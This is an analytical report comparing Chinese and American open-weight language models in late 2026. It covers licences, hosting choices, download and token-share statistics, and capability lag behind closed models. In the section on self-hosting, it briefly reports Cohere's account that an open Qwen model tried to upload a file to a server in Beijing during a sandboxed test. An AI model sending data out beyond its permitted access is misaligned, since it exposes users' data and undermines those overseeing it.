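# Chinese and American Open-Weight Language Models as the Main Practical Options, and What This Means for Criticism of Either Side

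## What open-weight models are and who makes them

An open-weight language model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. As of December 2026, most open-weight models in wide use come from companies in China or the United States. An organisation that rules out one country's models therefore tends to end up using the other's. People who argue about the safety or politics of one country's models are also arguing about the other's, even if they don't mean to.

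### Weights, licences and descendants

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these weights until the model predicts text well. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) compares them to dials. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without asking the developer.

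With a closed model, only the developer and perhaps a few partners have the weights. Users of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra send requests to a service and get answers back.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to publish the weights, the code used to prepare the training data and run the training, and all the training data that it can legally share. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, passed, but Llama 2, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not. According to Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, many developers would go further and ask for all the training data. People often mix the two labels up. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs.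 open-source AI* lists DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as open source, while Young classes both as open-weight. The difference matters because outsiders usually cannot check what went into an open-weight model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence determines what they may do with it. TechNode reports in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) that Alibaba's small Qwen4-35B-A3B comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets users modify the model and use it commercially. DeepSeek uses the similarly permissive MIT licence. Other developers write their own terms. Meta, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), offers free use to "many developers", but not all, and Moonshot AI's download page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a licence specific to that model. Brand and Lambert (2026),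 in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think licences in general are becoming more bespoke and more exclusionary.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material, such as a company's own support tickets, to produce a derivative model at a fraction of the original cost. Cloudflare, an American internet company, made its classification model Clef by fine-tuning an open model. Developers also build on their own models this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is its July model, Kimi K3, with more training, as Franzen explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

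Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer needs only the other model's answers, not its weights, so the method also works on closed models. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. American developers also draw on Chinese models. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, and they wonder whether a US government order against DeepSeek will also cover Nemotron. A model's "country" is therefore the country of the company that published its weights, though some of what went into them may come from elsewhere.

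### One request, three set-ups

A law firm that wants to summarize a client's contract with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from September 2026, can pay DeepSeek to run the model, pay another company to run it, or run it itself. This choice determines who reads the contract and who can change or withdraw the model.

If the firm uses DeepSeek's own service, its software sends the full text of the contract to DeepSeek's computers, which run the model and send the summary back. DeepSeek's terms and the law that binds the company determine what happens to the text afterwards. DeepSeek also decides which model answers. In September DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and announced that, from the 14th, it would route all requests for its flagship V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. A firm that had tested V4-Pro on its own contracts got a different model that day without changing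 its software. DeepSeek justified the switch by citing tests by several parties that put the new model ahead on performance, cost and speed. That may well be right, but customers of the service had no way to keep the old model.

A developer can also run out of capacity. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A model that will later be open may also be available at first only through the developer's service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried that model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, when the company was promising to release the weights on 4 November.

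Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the firm can instead use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The contract then goes to the provider, and DeepSeek does not receive it unless the provider passes it on. If the provider's servers are in the United States, the firm can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China. The provider now has most of the control that DeepSeek had. It picks the version, may compress the weights to save memory, can add its own filters and can drop the model from its list. But its competitors have the same weights, so a customer who dislikes a change at one provider can look for the model at another. Meta names seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of release, including Groq, Nebius and Together AI.

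Some companies are both developer and provider. Amazon offers its own model, Ergo, through its cloud service Bedrock, and customers can also download it and run it on their own hardware, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Running Ergo on Bedrock has the same implications for data and control as using any other developer's own service.

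The remaining option is self-hosting, which means running the downloaded model on hardware the firm owns or rents. The firm gets the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, and starts the model with a free program such as vLLM. DeepSeek's download page gives two commands for this, after which requests go to an address on the firm's own machine. The contract stays in the building or, if the hardware is rented, in the data centre. DeepSeek can't alter the firm's copy or take it back, though it can stop publishing new models.

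On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a risk policy that was gone from its website the next day. The Chinese news site 观察者网 described the policy in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), using copies that users had saved. According to the article, DeepSeek argued that open weights let people run a model locally, keep their data under their own control and depend less on a single supplier. The company also acknowledged that the safeguards it builds into its service are not included with the weights, and said it would test every model meant for open release without those safeguards. A firm that hosts the model itself therefore has to add any filters it wants.

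A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also has to control the network if it wants its contracts to stay in the building. The model's weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software around them can. Moonshot AI's instructions for loading Kimi K3.1 Pro with one common program turn on a setting that lets code from the download page run on the user's computer. A model working as an agent with access to files and the internet can also send data out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

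Hardware also limits who can run these models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and still take up 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed to half a byte each. 问舟 (2026) notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that this rules out practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. The law firm's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights, would need about 550 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta advertises the 816-billion-weight Muse Spark Open as a desktop model, but the setup consists of two Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Small models are much easier to run. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, which take up roughly 18 gigabytes at half a byte each, within reach of a good home computer. Most users who want to use the largest models without the developer's service will probably need an inference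 provider.

### The developers

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. In November 2026 it kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, which Stan notes is a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but it published Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. DeepSeek drew new attention to Chinese open weights with its R1 model in early 2025. The start-up Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes GLM. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model for cybersecurity in October. The US government has Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

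Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and Xiaomi, make open-weight models. MiniMax released M2.5 in February, which Raschka's survey *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers, and TechNode reported on a new flagship, M4, on 4 December. Xiaomi, the phone maker, develops the MiMo family. When Brand and Lambert wrote on 20 October, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three days later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher.

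In the United States, Meta did much to popularize open-weight models by releasing Llama in 2023. Its current open model is Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, but it keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, as Kitson reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss family and Google publishes the Gemma family, and both companies reserve their most capable systems for their own services. Alibaba now does the same with Qwen4-Max, so several companies have both open and closed models, and the two kinds no longer divide neatly by country.

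The chipmaker Nvidia makes Nemotron and, unusually, publishes most of the training data along with the weights. Ai2 makes OLMo. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model the company developed itself. Newer American start-ups have also released models, including Reflection with Beam and Thinking Machines Lab with Inkling.

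Mistral is the main developer outside China and the United States. In Amazon's own comparison, Mistral Large 4 solved 59.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 56.6% for Muse Spark Open, 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A user who wants neither a Chinese nor an American model therefore has an alternative, though with some loss of capability. Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India also published weights in early 2026.

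The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first as of 3 December and put Ergo, the best American model, about three months behind it.

The Chinese and American "sides" are only groupings of developers by country. The developers on each side do not act together, and Alibaba advertised Qwen4-Max as a better coder than Moonshot's Kimi as well as Anthropic's Claude. But some buyers do choose by country. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon explained Ergo partly by saying that customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider. When the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement in October, Brand and Lambert took the order as a further reason for America to have its own open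 models. That conclusion is natural, but a fault in DeepSeek's models is not evidence that Nemotron or Ergo is free of it. This leaves open what criticism of one side establishes if users who reject its models will usually choose the other side's.

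## How adoption is measured and how concentrated it is

How much criticism of one country's models helps the other's depends on how much people use each. Nobody can observe that use directly, because developers who publish their weights can't see who runs them. Researchers instead count downloads from Hugging Face, derivative models that people upload there, and the text that models process through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models and inference providers. Chinese developers have led on all of these counts since 2025. The counts differ on the size of the lead, which Chinese company is ahead, and how much use is left for developers elsewhere.

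### What each count records

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request, by a person or a program, to the servers that hold a model's files. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how much a model is used. A law firm that summarizes contracts with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds one download if it fetches the weights once and runs them for two years, and probably none if it uses an inference provider that already has a copy. A programmer whose test script fetches a small model again after every code change can add dozens in an afternoon. The count also excludes downloads from other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, so it probably understates the use of Chinese models inside China.

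Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed Hugging Face's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They give an example of automated downloads in which vLLM, a free program for running models, fetches a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. To limit such effects, they used internal Hugging Face records that count at most one download of each model per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old from their main analysis. Lambert and Brand had no such records for recent months. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 and have since relied on a program that reads the public totals every day.

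Raw and cleaned download counts can differ enormously. Users and programs downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a mid-year analysis that Hugging Face published in August 2026. By comparison, the whole dataset of Longpre and colleagues, which covers 851,000 models over five years, contains 2.2 billion downloads. The small model is an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search engines and does not generate text.

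Raw counts also favour small models, which are cheap to run and common in automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Across all models on Hugging Face, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, which the press compares, therefore barely affect the national totals.

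Derivatives are harder to produce by accident, because someone has to adapt a model, upload the result and name the parent in a tag. But an uploader may leave out the tag, and a derivative may never be used. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude files that only repackage a model for home computers, but a wave of spam in June 2024 still got through their filter. By their count, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen's share that month was 69%, so all other Chinese developers together had about one percentage point.

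The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model that tags Qwen is included. The mid-year analysis, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. It puts Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies roughly 58,000 for Meta. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) cites more than 170,000 from the autumn edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), published on 30 November. The increase since mid-year is consistent with the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day that Hugging Face reported. Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The company may be using a looser definition.

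OpenRouter's data comes closest to measuring work done, because it counts tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten most used open models. The Chinese share of these models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but this means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten. A developer whose customers are spread across many models can also show a share of zero.

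Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they considered its selection of models and its user base too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. A bank that runs Llama in its own data centre, for example, doesn't appear in those figures. But OpenRouter does capture some usage that downloads miss. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2% of the tokens despite having little presence on Hugging Face. DeepSeek had 31.1%. China leads on both measures, but Qwen leads in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in tokens. The ranking also changes quickly. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by the middle of 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 in seventh place.

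### The ATOM Report's totals

*The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, is the most detailed count that includes only language models. It covers about 1,500 well-known models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and embedding models, and they assign each model to a region by its developer's headquarters. The name comes from "American Truly Open Models", a project in which Lambert argues for more American open models, so he and Brand have some interest in showing that the United States is behind. However, they publish their list of models and take the download counts from Hugging Face.

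One count of downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 gives 1.15 billion for Chinese models (56.5%), 723 million for American ones (35.5%) and 163 million for European ones (8.0%). These figures add up to 2.04 billion, but the same source also gives a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period without explaining the difference. China passed the United States only in the summer of 2025.

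Economists often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues also use. It is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one region has everything and 0.33 if three regions have equal parts. For March 2026 the calculation is:

0.565² + 0.355² + 0.080² = 0.319 + 0.126 + 0.006 = 0.45

An index of 0.45 is equivalent to a market of 2.2 equally large regions (1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2). A year earlier, China had 97 million downloads, the United States 177 million and Europe 65 million, for an index of 0.39. Concentration therefore rose moderately, and the leader changed. The combined share of China and the United States rose more clearly, from 81% to 92%.

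Cumulative totals include the years when Mistral and then Meta led, so they lag behind current choices. Subtracting the March 2025 figures from those of March 2026 gives the downloads for that year alone: 1,053 million for China, 546 million for the United States and 98 million for Europe. China's share is 62%, Europe's falls below 6%, and the concentration index is 0.49. Chinese and American models together account for 94% of these downloads.

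Alibaba's Qwen has 942 million downloads, which is 82% of China's total and 46% of the world's in this count. All other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. Without Qwen's downloads, the United States would lead China by more than three to one. This doesn't predict what would happen if Alibaba stopped publishing, because many Qwen users would have picked another Chinese model if Qwen had not existed. DeepSeek, the company that US agencies have singled out, had 128 million downloads in January 2026, barely more than Mistral's 124 million, so a buyer who avoids DeepSeek avoids only a small part of the Chinese downloads.

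Qwen's position rests on small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as everything from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Lambert and Brand's table of the most downloaded models in each size class, from 23 May 2026, looks quite different from the national totals:

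| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Developer's country | Chinese models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | China | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million | China | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million | United States | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million | United States | 5 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million | United States | 5 |
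| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | United States | 5 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | China | 8 |

An American model has the most downloads in four of the seven size classes, including every class between 7 and 250 billion parameters. This doesn't show that American models are ahead in those classes, because two of the four leaders are Llama models from 2024, which have had longer to collect downloads, and Chinese developers hold 38 of the 70 places in the seven top tens. Still, firms that want a mid-sized model have had popular American options all along, which is easy to miss given China's overall lead of 427 million downloads. Europe does better than its total suggests in one class, 100 to 250 billion parameters, where Mistral holds second to fifth place.

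Because small models collect so many more downloads, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among the leading models in m's size class, b. A model with a score of 1 has as many downloads as the tenth-place model had at the same age.

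Thirty days after release, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million. To compare each model with others of similar size, we can divide its downloads by the number needed for tenth place in its size class at 30 days. Tenth place takes 500,000 downloads among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, so Qwen3.5-4B scores 4.8. It takes about 206,000 among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, so gpt-oss-120b scores 13.1, which means it did much better for its size.

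Lambert and Brand take RAM scores like this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular. The gpt-oss model still scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored 11.0 after 60. These scores are good evidence about those two models but weaker evidence about American models in general, since the Chinese GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days before falling to 7.4 after 90. Early scores can also mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads and a poor score of 0.59 after 90 days, but the 23 May table lists it with 16 million downloads, fourth among the largest models. Either many users adopted it late or an automated program began downloading it repeatedly. RAM adjusts for a model's size and age, but it counts automated downloads the same as any others.

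### Why the published shares disagree

Published figures for the Chinese and American shares differ widely. Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% and the United States 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report gives China 41% of the past year's downloads, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds that the American share was 36.5% and that the period ran from February 2025 to February 2026. *The ATOM Report* implies 56.5% for China and 35.5% for the United States.

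| Source | Models | Period | China | United States | Everyone else | China's part of the two-country total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, created in the period | August 2024 – August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 67.1% | 52% |
| Hugging Face | Models on the platform | February 2025 – February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 – March 2026 | 56.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% | 61% |

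The last column, which compares only China with the United States, varies much less than the others, from a narrow Chinese lead to a ratio of about three to two. Most of the variation between measures comes from the figures for everyone else.

Longpre and colleagues attribute 33.8% of downloads to uploads by private individuals and another 23.8% to international or online groups. Without these two categories, which have no country, China's share becomes 40.3% and the American share 37.3%, close to Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%. Hugging Face does not state how it treated uploads without a country, and its period is half a year later, so the match could be a coincidence. But it probably made a similar exclusion, because its report attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and groups without a clear location, which would not fit into the 22.5% left after the Chinese and American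 shares.

The results also depend on which models are counted. Longpre and colleagues include image generators, speech models and embedding models. Among the popular models they examined closely, text generation made up 20.3% of downloads in 2025, less than image generation at 23.0%. Lambert and Brand count only language models, which raises Qwen's share because Qwen is strongest in that category. Their longer period lowers it, because it includes the months when Llama was far ahead.

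Download shares also depend on who gets credit for modified copies. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model for laptops and 10,000 people download that version, one can credit the volunteer, who published the file, or Alibaba, which trained the model. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, uses a public record of Hugging Face's 30-day download counts and attributes each copy to the original model. By this count, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 29% in September 2025 to 51% in September 2026. Meta's share fell to 4.6% because total downloads nearly tripled while its own dropped by 19%, from 50.7 to 40.8 million a month.

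The choice affects developers unevenly. In the same article, copies on other people's accounts made up 38% of Qwen's downloads, 70% of Mistral's and only 8% of OpenAI's. *The ATOM Report* concentrates on the developers' main releases, so it may miss more of Mistral's use than of any other developer's. If those percentages also held in earlier years, crediting copies to the original developer would roughly double Mistral's total relative to Qwen's, but Europe would still be a distant third.

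The largest download figure in circulation comes from Alibaba, which told Bloomberg in August that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Rai compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, which mixes a company's own count with a platform's. Based on The Stochastic Parrot's figures, Qwen had about 450 million downloads in September, including copies, and at that pace 3 billion would take more than six months. Alibaba may have included other platforms or a wider range of derivatives. Qwen is well ahead of Google and Meta however downloads are counted, but the seven-to-one ratio to Google is not reliable.

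Research papers provide a check that doesn't depend on downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models scientists name in their publications. In papers that use a single model family, Chinese families make up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone makes up 49.9%. These figures are close to the ATOM share for China and The Stochastic Parrot's share for Qwen. OpenAI's gpt-oss appears in 0.7% of these papers, although it leads two size classes by downloads. Researchers often need a family with many sizes and a licence that allows changes, so their preferences may not carry over to companies. Still, automated test scripts don't inflate these counts, so the agreement makes it unlikely that Qwen's lead is only an artefact of repeated downloads.

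### Developers outside China and the United States

The 92% figure for the two countries depends partly on how Lambert and Brand sort developers. They use three regions and have no category for the rest of the world. They count AI21 Labs, which was founded in Israel, as American, and their European group consists of Mistral and Hugging Face's own small models. Their list of developers by region omits Cohere from Canada, Sarvam from India, and all South Korean companies.

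South Korea is the most obvious exception to the pattern of Chinese and American models being the main practical options. Hugging Face reports that the Korean government chose five national champions in 2025, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, and that three Korean models were on the platform's trending page at once in February 2026. Trending measures attention, which fades quickly, and Hugging Face estimates that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. But it also finds that people tend to use models from their own region the most. A company in Seoul may therefore have more practical options than the global totals suggest, particularly if it needs a model that is good at Korean.

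The combined share of China and the United States would fall from 92% to 80% only if developers outside the three regions had about 305 million downloads that Lambert and Brand didn't count. Mistral, the most successful developer outside the two countries, had 124 million in January. Canada, India, South Korea and others together seem unlikely to have two and a half times as many, so the broad picture for language models is probably right despite the crude sorting.

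Unaffiliated developers are a more serious challenge, since Longpre and colleagues credit individuals and online groups with well over half of recent downloads. But much of this is repackaging. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year, and they mainly convert other people's models into formats that run faster or on smaller machines. A user who worries about what Alibaba put into Qwen's training can't avoid it by using a volunteer's compressed copy. It still matters who made the copy, because the volunteer decides which version people get and could change it.

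Longpre and colleagues also trace copies back to the original models where uploaders have named them. Even after this adjustment, developers outside the top 20 account for more than half of downloads. This part of the ecosystem is decentralized, but it grew up around Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles. Those adaptations are no use for text tasks such as summarizing contracts. Concentration among all models fell sharply from 2022 to 2024 and began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of the past year's downloads.

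Sorting by headquarters also hides how much the two countries' developers use each other's work. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face found in mid-2026 that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. Some of these are probably conversions by chipmakers, since AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than anyone else, over 200 each, to demonstrate their hardware. Chinese developers also build on American models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the ten most downloaded models between 50 and 100 billion parameters, by further training Meta's Llama. It counts as Chinese under Lambert and Brand's rule, but a user who objects to either Chinese or American training methods would have reason to avoid it.

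All these percentages are shares of open-weight use, which is the smaller part of AI use worldwide. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The open share may have grown since. On Vercel, an American platform for web developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, 龙 reports. A company that gives up Qwen can also move to a closed service, but the strongest of these again come from American suppliers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

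## Which open-weight models a user can choose between in late 2026

Someone choosing a model in December 2026 needs one that can do the task, fits on the available hardware, costs little enough to run and has a licence that allows the intended use. For example, a researcher who wants to inspect a model's training data can use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia has also published the model's training recipes. A company that wants a coding agent would be unlikely to consider it, because in Amazon's tests Nemotron solved 4.1% of a set of software tasks, while Amazon's own Ergo solved 65.4%.

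Even within programming, which model does better depends on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares Inkling, an American model, with the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change, Inkling scored 25% and Sonnet 11%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Inkling scored 13% and Sonnet 30%. An overall score averages over differences like these, so users can rely on it only to narrow the list of models.

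### How far they lag behind closed models

Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a score and a later model matching it. To calculate it, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He then looks for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high:

lag on day t = t − first day on which a public closed model had reached the open model's score

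Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release on 1 December, so Ergo's lag on 3 December was 177 days. A model's lag grows by one day every day, and the lag of open-weight models as a group shrinks only when someone releases a better open-weight model.

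Among the models Raschka discusses, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release, at 64 days. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130, and Ergo 175, the longest. These figures compare only public models. Anthropic or OpenAI may have had models with the same scores in private for months, in which case the open-weight models are further behind what those companies can build.

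Counting in days also hides how uneven progress is. Ergo and Kimi are 84 days and 14 index points apart. Kimi and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December with 368 points, are 93 days and 31 points apart. The second gap is about as long in days but more than twice as large in points.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. This is compatible with Raschka's three months for Kimi, because Epoch's average includes times when the newest open model was already old. Epoch describes the 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so its figure probably predates the autumn models. The scores are also too imprecise for a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag to mean much. Epoch gives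 Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, a score of 151.6 with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the gap.

On 17 benchmarks with results through about mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose makers keep the questions or answers secret.

These figures differ from Raschka's partly because they are calculated differently. The 17-benchmark comparison measures how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first reached it. Suppose one closed model reaches 50% in January, another reaches 60% in June, and an open model jumps from 45% to 60% in August. By Raschka's method, the open model is two months behind. The 17-benchmark comparison would count a lag of seven months at 50% and two months at 60%, for an average of four and a half. But it uses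 the same method for public and private benchmarks, so the method can't explain why the lag on private ones is nearly twice as long.

The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public benchmarks, or let more of the published questions slip into the training data. This would raise their public scores without improving the models as much on new tasks. Testers may also add to the difference, because some keep their questions secret by avoiding the Chinese developers' own services and using other inference providers, which sometimes run a model slightly worse than its developer does.

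A change in one widely used ranking fits this explanation. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, basing 60% of the new version on tests with private questions or held-out answers. Four days before the revision, Willison had reported scores of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model. He noted that no open-weight model, or model about to become one, had scored so close to the leaders before. On the new version, Opus still scored 58 but Kimi scored 46, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12.

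The secrecy of the questions can't explain the whole change, because Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests and added harder scientific work. Kimi did worst there, scoring 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the old version, Kimi had the highest score of any model, 67%. The larger gap is probably the better guide for a user whose work doesn't resemble any published benchmark, though there may be hardly any gap for command-line programming.

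### Ergo and Amazon's comparison

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them, called the active weights, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model faster and cheaper to run, although the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the model handles up to a million tokens at once and reads only text. Fried reports in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026) that it costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written on Amazon's own service. She points out that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money by running it.

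According to KIberblick, the licence lets companies use Ergo commercially, modify it and sell the result. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over twelve months. A bank can therefore use Ergo in its own support chat, but most established inference providers can't offer it without Amazon's agreement. The licence also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

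Amazon published Ergo's scores on 12 benchmarks next to those of seven other open-weight models. Amazon chose the benchmarks, wrote three of them and ran many of the tests. The table shows scores on four of the 12 benchmarks for six of those seven models and one closed model.

| Model | Developer | AI SWE (Amazon's own) | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
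| Ergo | Amazon, US | 65.4 | 31.5 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 58.6 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 51.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 44.3 | 30.2 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 39.4 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 28.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 26.4 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
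| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 85.3 | 62.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |

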